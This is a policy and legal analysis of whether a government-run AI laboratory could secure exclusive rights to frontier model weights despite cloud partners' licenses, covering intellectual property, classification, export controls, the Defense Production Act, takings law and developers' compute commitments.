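A new owner of intellectual property must usually honor licenses the old owner granted. Someone who buys a patent is bound by its existing licenses, even without knowing about them, because the seller cannot transfer more rights than it has. If the government bought an OpenAI patent that Microsoft was already licensed to use, Microsoft could keep using the invention.

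But the new owner need not take on every promise in the license agreement. In *DataTreasury v. Wells Fargo* (2008), the patent appeals court held that the buyer of a patent was bound by an existing license but not by the agreement's arbitration clause, because only terms about the actual use of the patent passed to the buyer. By similar reasoning, a government that bought OpenAI's patents might have to let Microsoft use them, but might not have to deliver new models or take in Microsoft's engineers. OpenAI would remain responsible for those promises.

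Copyright law addresses the same problem in 17 U.S.C. 205(e). A non-exclusive license, recorded or not, prevails over a conflicting transfer of the copyright if the owner signed the license in writing and the licensee took it before the transfer. A signed license taken after the transfer also prevails if the licensee took it in good faith, without notice of the transfer, and before the new owner recorded the transfer.

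This rule would matter most for software. Suppose OpenAI signed a license in 2026 letting Microsoft use its future code, agreed in 2028 to run a government laboratory, and had its staff write new training code there in 2029. American copyright normally belongs first to the employer of the people who wrote the work, so OpenAI would own the code for at least an instant before the copyright passed to the government. Microsoft could argue that its license survived the transfer because it was signed two years before the laboratory agreement.

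The government could reply that nobody can take a license to code before the code exists. By 2029 the operating contract would have transferred the copyright in advance, and Microsoft would probably have known about the laboratory. Section 205(e) does not specify when a license to a future work begins.

These rules only partly apply to model weights. No kind of contract lets OpenAI give away what it no longer has, so the order and wording of the agreements would still matter. But the copyright rule applies only to copyrighted work, and weights may have no copyright. The patent statutes were written for inventions, and a file of weights is more the result of using an invention than an invention itself.

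Trade secret law, which protects weights better, gives less importance to formal title. Two companies can each lawfully know the same secret. If Microsoft had already received OpenAI's training methods under licence, they would remain in its files and its engineers' memories after the government bought them. But if Microsoft had never received Model B, it would have only OpenAI's promise to provide it. The government is therefore in its best position against a cloud partner when government staff control the new weights from the day training begins.

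### A fine-tuned commercial model

In Model A, the tuned version of a commercial model, public work is hard to separate from private work. The operator developed the original weights at private expense, so they are background technology. Paying for the tuning would not give the government title to the original weights or affect Microsoft's license to them.

If the government bought the original as a commercial product, it might get no more rights than an ordinary customer. Under the current rules, agencies are to accept the licenses that sellers usually offer the public, if those licenses are lawful and meet the agency's needs. The federal personnel agency, OPM, notes that the rewrite of the FAR also removed its standard license clause for commercial software. The government would have to negotiate anything beyond the seller's usual terms, such as a right to retrain the model.

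Under the Energy Department's operating terms, the government automatically gets a license to background technology that the operator specifically uses in the work. If the operator labels the original weights as private data, officials may copy and use them but generally can't disclose them outside the government or use them "for purposes of manufacture". Exceptions cover support contractors and emergency repairs, among other cases. These limits were designed for things like engineering drawings, and it is unclear whether training a new model from old weights counts as manufacture.

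The operator may also withhold background technology unless the contract requires delivery. A government could then have a license to the original weights and a tuned model running on its machines, but no separate copy of the original model. That would make it harder to repeat the tuning with better data or to check what the operator had changed.

It may be unclear whether the tuned version counts as new work. The Department of Energy text excludes "minor modifications" of private data and software from the government's unlimited rights. An operator could argue that the change was minor because fine-tuning may take less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the original. The government could answer that a small amount of training can give a model an important new ability. The outcome may depend on whether the change is measured by the computing used or by what the model can do.

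Under the laboratory clauses, who owns a modified model may depend on whether its weights count as software or technical data. The clauses define private software to include minor modifications, so a lightly tuned model might remain private technology if weights are software. Their definition of other private data does not include such modifications. If weights are technical data, the government therefore has a better argument that it owns the new version, although it would still need permission to use whatever remained of the old one.

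The rules for combined software are also hard to apply to a fully fine-tuned model. Under the general FAR terms, any portion of a new program that incorporates the private software stays under the same restrictions. The Energy Department's clauses restrict only the portions "consisting of" the private software. Those portions can be identified when a program has separate files, but full fine-tuning adjusts the original weights throughout the model. An engineer can calculate the changes by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, but the changes can't run by themselves.

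A separate adapter would give the government a much clearer claim. The laboratory could own the small file its staff trained and use the original model under a license, which would protect the government's additions without taking the model away from anyone.

### A new model and the older technology behind it

The government has a stronger claim to Model B because its weights are created only after the operating contract takes effect. At an Energy Department laboratory, the government would own them under the standard data clause. Microsoft would need both a license that covered a model someone else owned and a way to get a copy of the weights. The third premise is therefore doubtful, at least as a claim to the weights themselves.

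The premise is much stronger for the code and methods that OpenAI would use to train Model B. They existed before the operating contract, and OpenAI had already licensed at least some of them to Microsoft. The government can't gain priority by claiming rights in "first produced" data, since it did not pay for the first production. It could buy the technology from OpenAI, but under the ordinary rules Microsoft's license would still apply.

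A public claim is weakest on background technology because the cloud partner obtained its rights to that technology first. Every priority rule that might help the government with a new model depends on the government obtaining its right before anyone else. The government could own every weight in Model B while Microsoft lawfully used the same older methods to build a competing model.

The government could also become dependent on its operator because it does not control the older code. To replace OpenAI, officials would need to let another company use OpenAI's private software. The Energy Department clause allows the government to share restricted software with service contractors, and federal rules have traditionally treated running government-owned equipment as a service. That might allow a new operator to keep the existing system running. But the license covers only the computers for which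 the government acquired the software and their replacements, so it may not cover training a much larger model at an additional site.

Records would help to decide which code was private, but the boundary would become less clear each month. OpenAI might bring in a million lines of training code and change 5,000 of them a week in the laboratory. Some edits would be minor and remain private, while others would be new software that the government owned. If staff copied improvements between the laboratory and OpenAI's commercial business, it could be very hard to tell who had paid for a particular method.

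The rules on labels somewhat favor the government. Under the Department of Energy text, if a contractor delivers data with no copyright notice or notice of restricted rights, officials may presume they have unlimited rights. The contractor normally has six months to ask permission to correct an accidental omission. Such an omission could reduce OpenAI's protection against the government, but it would not cancel a license OpenAI had already given Microsoft.

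Training data raises the same problem of origins. An operator might use its older commercial model to write training examples for Model B. If its staff generated the examples under the government contract, the government would have a good claim to own them as first-produced data. If OpenAI had generated them a year earlier, they would be background technology, and Microsoft might already have a copy. Model B could be trained on both sets, leaving no reliable way to separate their effects on its weights.

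The government's newest AI purchasing clause also leaves older technology with its supplier. The General Services Administration, which runs many federal purchasing programs, put the clause into effect on October 19, 2026. It mainly protects government data when agencies use language models, so it is not a template for a public laboratory. Its definition of "Background Data" includes intellectual property that existed before the contract or was developed independently, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The final wording also excludes that material from the definition of the model's outputs.

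Rewriting everything, as for Model C, would avoid the problem but give up much of the operator's head start. If the operator reused more of its existing technology, the laboratory could produce a frontier model sooner, but a cloud partner might already have the right to use more of the technology underlying that model.

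## Government powers to suspend, override or buy out a cloud partner's rights

Even if a cloud partner's license covered a model made in a government laboratory, and government title did not defeat it, officials could still try to block the license or end it by law. The argument's fourth premise is that they could not do so at an acceptable cost. Several existing powers might help, but Congress and past presidents created them for other purposes, such as protecting military secrets and speeding up weapons production. Some would let the government use a model and others would only stop particular people from using it, so exclusive public control would require both kinds.

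### Classifying a model made in the laboratory

Classifying information takes little effort and needs no new law. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most national security secrets. Officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do.

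Model B, the new model that company staff train on government machines, would pass the ownership test even if OpenAI kept title, because OpenAI would have made it for the government. A model that OpenAI trained at its own expense for ChatGPT would not pass, however dangerous it was. Background technology, such as a company's training code, would not pass either. Taking the code into a classified building does not make the company's own copy secret, although officials could classify the laboratory's changes to it.

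Once Model B was classified, OpenAI could show it only to people with a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". The clearance requirement would not keep the cloud partners out, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all employ cleared staff. In 2022 the Pentagon chose these four companies to supply cloud services at every level of classification. In June 2026 AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, announced further authorizations to run AI models for sensitive but unclassified defense work.

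The main barrier is the need-to-know requirement, which limits access to people who require the information to carry out an authorized government function. Selling Copilot subscriptions is not such a function, so Microsoft's commercial license would not give it a need to know. If the government hired Microsoft to host Model B, some Microsoft engineers would need access for that job, but they could not use the weights in Microsoft's own products.

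The order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, so they could not classify a harmless model just to keep it from Microsoft. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A general discovery about how to train models might therefore stay unclassified, even if a model built with it was classified.

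The nearest equivalent for private work is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the government has no stake in the invention. The inventor can claim compensation. An AI developer can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and developers already keep many of their methods as trade secrets.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

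Export controls can apply to a commercial model that officials have no power to classify. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce applied them to two of Anthropic's models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12 ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.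 Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce's letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. The letter did not formally ban them. Commerce sends such "is-informed" letters to individual companies, and they take effect without public rulemaking. Just Security notes that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not have to.

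Commerce began to relax the controls on June 26, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so they lasted 18 days. S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, but DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the restrictions had ended after Anthropic made several security commitments.

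The suspension reached the cloud companies through Anthropic. AWS (2026) told its customers that Anthropic had asked it on June 12 to revoke all users' access to both models. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 "as quickly as possible" at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The published accounts describe a letter to Anthropic but no separate orders to the cloud companies. Commerce did not need any, because a company that resells a model needs the developer's permission to keep offering it.

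Amazon also had a part in how the episode began. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government received their report before the letter went out. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. Kessler told the committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

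### What an export control would do to a domestic license

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are American companies, so a rule restricting foreigners' access would not stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a model in the United States. A restriction on "in-country transfer" would not stop it either, because the term refers to transfers within a foreign country, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Microsoft would keep its rights, but they would be worth less because it would need a license to share the model with foreign engineers or sell it abroad.

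The June order shut down a worldwide service only because Anthropic could not separate American citizens and permanent residents from its other users. A cloud partner that wanted Model B for internal work could limit access to a short list of people in those two groups, and the same kind of order might then barely slow it down.

Commerce's legal authority over Fable 5 was also open to challenge. The department relied on one provision that lets it set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and another that covers items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that the order nevertheless covered all foreign nationals, and that the rules may exempt software already in wide circulation.

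It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such use, which suggests that many members thought the law did not yet cover it. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted the controls before the end of the month.

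These doubts would matter less for a government laboratory, which would mainly want to control the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes controls on weights, on dangerous outputs and on any access to a running model, and finds that controls on weights fit the law best. Giving a foreign engineer a file of weights is much closer to an ordinary export than answering the engineer's question is.

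Even a valid export control would not give the government a copy of a model or the right to use one. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which accurately describes what export controls can do. For a public laboratory, they would work best as a supplement, by keeping a model that Microsoft already had from spreading abroad.

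### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to obtaining a model. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The power to set priorities does not cover employment contracts, so the government could place an order with OpenAI but could not force an individual researcher to work on it.

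OpenAI might resist an order for its weights because it normally sells access to its best models, not copies of them, and Commerce's rules let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. The government could answer that the statute covers anyone the president finds capable of doing the work. No court has decided how this argument applies to an AI model.

A priority order, which puts the government ahead of other customers, matters more for physical goods than for software. If a factory makes ten engines a month and the Army needs all ten, other customers get none that month. But OpenAI could supply the same model to both the government and Microsoft, so a priority order would give the government use of the model without shutting Microsoft out. The order could still give the government sole use of scarce resources, such as a cluster of chips for six months.

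The power to allocate comes closer to exclusivity, because the president can attach conditions. Officials might try to allocate all copies of Model B to the government, but the Act requires the president to find that a material is scarce and critical before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. It would be odd to call a file scarce when copying it costs almost nothing. The government could argue that the capability is scarce even if copies are not, but this would be a new use of the law.

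The Defense Production Act may be most useful for its protection against claims for damages. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody is liable for damages for an act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an appeals court held that this liability shield could excuse delays caused by military priorities, even when officials had made their requests informally. Eastern had ordered nearly 100 jets in the 1960s, and many arrived late. McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War, because the military's needs had taken priority for engines and other parts. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the appeals court reversed the judgment. The government could have compelled compliance, and the court did not want to penalize a company for cooperating before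 it was forced to.

If a priority order took OpenAI's training chips and delayed Microsoft's next model, the case would be a close match. Withholding Model B from Microsoft is different, because making a model for the government does not by itself prevent OpenAI from licensing it to others. OpenAI would need an order requiring it to withhold the model. Even if that order exceeded the president's powers, the shield might still protect OpenAI for obeying it. An operator worried about a claim from Microsoft might therefore ask for an order before signing an operating contract.

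The Act's immunity covers only the company that complies. It would not cancel Microsoft's license or make Microsoft delete a copy it already held. OpenAI also could not count on the Act to recover money it paid Microsoft to avoid a lawsuit. Two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, sought repayment from the government after settling with veterans. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Act gave them immunity from certain claims but no right to be repaid.

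Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding law moved the date from September 30, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would extend the Act for five years. Congress usually renews the Act but has let it lapse at least twice, for most of a year from October 1990 and again in the autumn of 2025.

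The liability shield would remain in force if the Defense Production Act lapsed, because it is one of four provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A company that had obeyed an order before the lapse would keep its defense, but the president could not issue new priority orders until Congress renewed the Act.

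### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Pentagon officials said they might invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage military systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that the two threats were contradictory, since the government would be treating Claude as essential and the company as a danger.

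Anthropic did not give way, and Hegseth chose the label. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose models they sold. All three kept offering Claude to customers for work outside defense.

The first court rulings reached opposite results. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington, reviewing a designation under a different statute, declined to suspend it during the case. It gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses.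 In mid-June Rozenshtein, who considers the designation "legally dubious", wrote that Anthropic was still fighting it in court.

Neither ruling decided whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to hand over or alter a model, because the government never used the Act. The label could only exclude Anthropic from military supply chains, and it gave the Pentagon no right to Claude. The dispute is still useful evidence of the drawbacks of compulsion. More than three months after the deadline passed, the parties were in court with conflicting preliminary rulings, and the Pentagon had lost a supplier whose model it had wanted to use more freely.

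### Using protected work without permission

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government can already use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's consent. The owner can only sue the United States for compensation, and cannot get an injunction to stop the government or a contractor working for it with its authorization. Officials can also use this power as leverage in negotiations. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, they raised the possibility of buying generic versions of Cipro, an antibiotic patented by Bayer, and Bayer cut its price to the government by almost half.

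Under this statute, a laboratory could use a training method that OpenAI had patented, even if OpenAI had promised someone else an exclusive license. That matters less now that Microsoft's license is non-exclusive.

The statute only lets the government use intellectual property. Courts have compared this to the government taking a license for itself, which leaves the owner and its other licensees free to keep using the property. The statute covers only patents, copyrights and a few similar rights. It might not cover the most valuable parts of a model, because the weights may not be protected by copyright and methods kept secret are not patented. It also does not require anyone to give the government a file it does not already have.

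### When ending a license is a taking

The government could end a cloud partner's rights completely by taking them and paying for them. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The amendment does not give the president a general power to take property, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled that no law allowed it. The mills went back to their owners less than two months after the seizure.

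The original Defense Production Act would have been the most obvious statute for overriding a cloud partner's rights, because it let the government requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But Microsoft holds a license rather than a plant, and the laboratory would already have buildings and machines. The government would probably need a new act of Congress to cancel Microsoft's rights.

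Officials might not need to cancel a cloud partner's contract, because a company can lose the benefit of a contract without a taking. Omnia Commercial had a contract to buy steel plate from Allegheny Steel at less than the market price. In 1917 the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would make the next year and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia sued for its lost profits. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract, and that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things."

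If the government took all the output of OpenAI's laboratory staff, Microsoft would be in much the same position as Omnia, because the supplier it expected future models from would now have to make them for the government. By the same reasoning, the government would owe Microsoft nothing. But Allegheny had no choice about the steel, whereas OpenAI would normally choose to sign an operating contract. Microsoft would then have a much stronger claim against OpenAI, which could not easily blame the government for a contract it had signed voluntarily.

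Microsoft would answer *Omnia* by arguing that it has a right in the model itself. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a boatbuilder failed to finish a Navy contract, and the Navy took over the unfinished hulls. Unpaid suppliers held liens on the hulls, meaning legal claims on them as security for the debt. The suppliers could not enforce the liens once the government owned the hulls, and the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. A license differs from a lien, but if Congress ordered Microsoft to delete copies of a model that it already lawfully held, Microsoft's loss would be closer to the suppliers' than to Omnia's.

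Model weights and training methods can probably be property under the Fifth Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret research data to register its pesticides. The agency wanted to use some of the data when it considered competitors' products and to disclose some to the public.

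Monsanto's takings claim depended on what it had been entitled to expect. Between 1972 and 1978, the law promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing data from those years in breach of that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because it knew the conditions when it submitted the data. Similarly, if Congress announced today that no private license could cover models made in public laboratories, a cloud partner that signed a new contract next year would have a weak takings claim. Microsoft could have a stronger one, because it signed its contract before any such rule existed.

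The Court also treated the power to exclude others as central to owning a trade secret. OpenAI can exclude others from its unpublished methods, but a non-exclusive licensee such as Microsoft cannot. Microsoft would therefore lose nothing it had been promised if the government merely used the same methods, but it would lose its only right to them if the government barred it from using them.

The government may have no cloud partner's rights to take at a laboratory run by Anthropic, because no published term gives Amazon or Google rights in a model that Anthropic never releases.

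*Monsanto* also confirmed that an owner usually cannot stop a lawful taking if it can sue for compensation afterward. The government could therefore end Microsoft's license at once, and a dispute over the price, even one lasting years, need not delay the laboratory. A challenge to the legality of the taking could stop it much sooner, as happened when the steel companies challenged the seizure of their mills.

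### What compensation might cost

Just compensation is normally the fair market value of what the owner lost, regardless of how much the government gained. One way to value a license is to estimate how much better off it makes the holder each year. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can do that calculation properly, but hypothetical figures can illustrate why the scope of a buyout matters so much.

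Suppose Congress ended some or all of Microsoft's rights at the start of 2029, with four years left on the license. In a narrow buyout, Microsoft would lose only models made in the government laboratory. Selling Model B would have added an assumed $500 million a year to its profits, beyond what it could earn from OpenAI's ordinary models. In a broad buyout, Microsoft would lose every OpenAI model, and replacing them would cost it $8 billion a year. The calculation discounts each year's loss by 10 percent a year because money that arrives later is worth less today.

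| | Government-made models only | All OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed loss each year | $0.5 billion | $8 billion |
| Total over four years | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Value at the start of 2029 | About $1.6 billion | About $25.4 billion |

The narrow figure could fall much further. If the two sides thought there was a 30 percent chance that the license covered Model B, they might settle for around $500 million. If the model were classified and Microsoft could never have sold it, its right to the model might be worth almost nothing. Microsoft would object that the government should not be able to lower the price by classifying the model first, but a court could accept that the government had a genuine, separate reason for secrecy.

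The broad figure depends mainly on how easily Microsoft could replace what it lost. Microsoft already buys models from Anthropic and develops its own, so it could not fairly claim all the profits of every product that uses OpenAI's technology. But its OpenAI license is royalty-free, and buying equivalent models at market prices would be expensive for a company of its size.

Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. This shows the scale of the relationship, but it is not a good estimate of the license's price. The figure is revenue before costs, and ending the license would not necessarily end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for cloud services. It also leaves out the benefit Microsoft gets from putting OpenAI's models into its own products.

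A government that wanted only the new weights would have no reason to pay for the broad buyout. It could classify Model B, own it and, if necessary, buy out a doubtful claim for a small fraction of the laboratory's construction cost. This makes the fourth premise weak for government-made models, especially since Microsoft might also accept payment for a negotiated waiver. The premise is stronger for background technology, because Congress could pay billions to end Microsoft's right to OpenAI's older methods and Microsoft's engineers would still know them.

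## Whether minimum cloud spending and partner-made chips would tie an operator down

A cloud partner with no rights to a government-made model could still make it expensive for a developer to work for the government. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion for computing power over roughly the next decade, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. It also runs its models partly on chips that Amazon and Google designed, so it would have to rewrite some of its software to use other chips.

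A minimum spending commitment creates a debt. If Anthropic bought too little from Google, Google could sue for the shortfall, but it could not demand Claude or a model that belonged to the government. That would change only if the models were pledged as collateral, and the published accounts of the minimums describe no such pledge. The commitment could still deter Anthropic from moving work to a public laboratory, because Anthropic would have to keep paying for cloud capacity it had stopped using while somebody also paid for the government's machines.

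### What Anthropic owes the three clouds

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, takes these minimums from the amended prospectus of November 2 and spreads each one evenly over its contract:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
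| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

The averages add up to about $34 billion a year, but these figures can change quickly. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another amendment on November 10 raised Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, but doesn't break down the increase by supplier. Anthropic amended the filing at least three times before the offering, so the minimums in the final prospectus may differ slightly from those in the table.

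If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. The published grounds for ending them do not include taking a government contract or needing less capacity than expected.

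The Microsoft agreement also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving late. If a government laboratory opened during such a delay, Anthropic might be able to cancel the late capacity and do the laboratory's work on the laboratory's machines, without owing Microsoft for the cancelled capacity.

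Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI and computing business, are much easier to leave. They are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

### OpenAI's larger and vaguer promises

OpenAI's commitment to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services is about twice Anthropic's largest minimum. The companies announced it in October 2025 without giving an end date, yearly schedule or penalty for buying less. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026. If all of that were cloud spending, OpenAI would spend $250 billion in a little over six years at the same rate. It would take longer if the $10 billion includes the share of its revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

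OpenAI also raised its commitment to Amazon's cloud by $100 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder. As part of that deal, OpenAI said it would buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. The companies have not published the terms on which OpenAI could leave the deal.

Announced totals like these can be a poor guide to what a company must pay. The Decoder also relayed a report that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google's cloud over five years. Anthropic's October filing then gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner cautions that the two figures may cover different agreements, since Anthropic separately expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. OpenAI's $250 billion could be a firm minimum or could include purchases that depend on what Microsoft delivers.

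### When moving $5 billion of training would cost extra

Suppose a government laboratory took over training work that would have cost Anthropic $5 billion a year at Google, and suppose Google's contract set an equal minimum of $16.5 billion for every year. The extra cost would depend on how much Anthropic had been planning to spend there:

| Planned yearly spending at Google | After moving $5 billion | Shortfall payment |
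|---|---|---|
| $16.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $19 billion | $14 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $21.5 billion | $16.5 billion | None |

Each contract has its own minimum, so heavy spending at Amazon would not make up for a shortfall at Google. The published accounts do not give the period over which the contracts measure spending. If Google measures it over the whole term, Anthropic could fall behind in 2028 and catch up by 2033 without paying anything extra.

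Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that rate, which is above $34 billion. But $5.0 billion of the quarter's cost was for short-term capacity. The rest comes to about $19 billion a year, less than the combined even averages of $27.5 billion for Google and Amazon. Microsoft's contract had not yet begun. If the minimums were equal every year, Anthropic might already be below them, and each dollar of work it moved away from those clouds would add a dollar to the shortfall.

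The true minimums probably start lower and rise, because suppliers are still building much of the capacity. Anthropic's costs are also rising, by about 77 percent between the second and third quarters.

The short-term capacity also gives Anthropic an easy way to avoid a shortfall. Anthropic rented those machines at a price "significantly more than" that of comparable long-term capacity, according to the amended filing quoted by Rijo. If $5 billion of training a year moved from Google to government machines, Anthropic could fill the space at Google with work it now does on the short-term machines. It would pay Google the same amount and could stop renting some of the costlier capacity, so the move might save it money.

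This works only while Anthropic is short of computing power. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while much of its cloud bill is fixed. If demand fell just as the laboratory opened, Anthropic would have no work for the idle machines. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which makes excess capacity less likely.

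Anthropic could afford a $5 billion shortfall in any case, since it held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share offering. The minimums would be a much bigger obstacle if the government wanted the whole company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses more computing for research and development than for serving customers, so a laboratory could absorb far more than $5 billion of work a year. If Anthropic gave up its commercial business to work only for the government, it would lose the revenue it needs to pay the clouds and would still owe them about $34 billion a year on average. The government would then have to cover those payments, settle the contracts or let the company fail.

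### Whether the contracts forbid outside machines

No published term stops Anthropic or OpenAI from training models on someone else's machines. Anthropic already does so on a large scale. Besides the three clouds and SpaceXAI, it has deals with two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda. It is also setting up its own data centers under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic could hardly have signed all these deals if Google or Amazon had a general right to its training work.

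Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal with OpenAI in October 2025. Before then, it might have used that right to claim the first chance to equip a laboratory that OpenAI ran.

The unpublished parts of the contracts could still contain a narrower restriction. For example, Anthropic might have promised to train some share of each new model on Amazon's chips. In January 2025, FTC staff reported conditions on sharing benefits with other clouds. Those conditions could include such a promise, but Anthropic has since spread its work over many more suppliers.

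Anthropic also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with its suppliers. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, warned that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment to Anthropic, both sales and funding would suffer, because the two companies are also Anthropic's largest revenue counterparties. An operator might turn down public work to protect those relationships even if no contract clause required it to.

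### Moving between Trainium, TPUs and other chips

Amazon designs an AI chip called Trainium, and Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), which many companies install in their data centers. Making or renting out a chip gives a company no right to the models that run on it, so an operator's tie to the chips is purely technical.

The same weights can work on any of these chips, but the code around them is harder to move. A large model is too big to train on one chip, so engineers split it across thousands in a way that suits each chip's memory and the links between chips. They also write kernels, short programs that do the heaviest calculations using features of one type of chip. They may even size a model's layers to match the blocks of numbers that a chip multiplies most efficiently.

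To move training to new hardware, engineers would first reassemble the model from its pieces and divide it again for the new machines. They would then replace the kernels and reorganize the traffic between chips. Finally, they would check the result by running the same training steps on both systems and comparing the outputs, because chips round numbers differently and a small error can grow over weeks until it ruins a run. Running a finished model on new chips is easier because it involves less communication between chips and no long training run that errors could ruin.

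Code that is poorly adapted to the hardware can still work, but it wastes money. If Anthropic's training code ran at 70 percent of its usual efficiency on the government's machines, the laboratory would need about $7.1 billion of capacity to do $5 billion of work. Engineers could narrow that gap over time, but rival developers would move ahead while they did.

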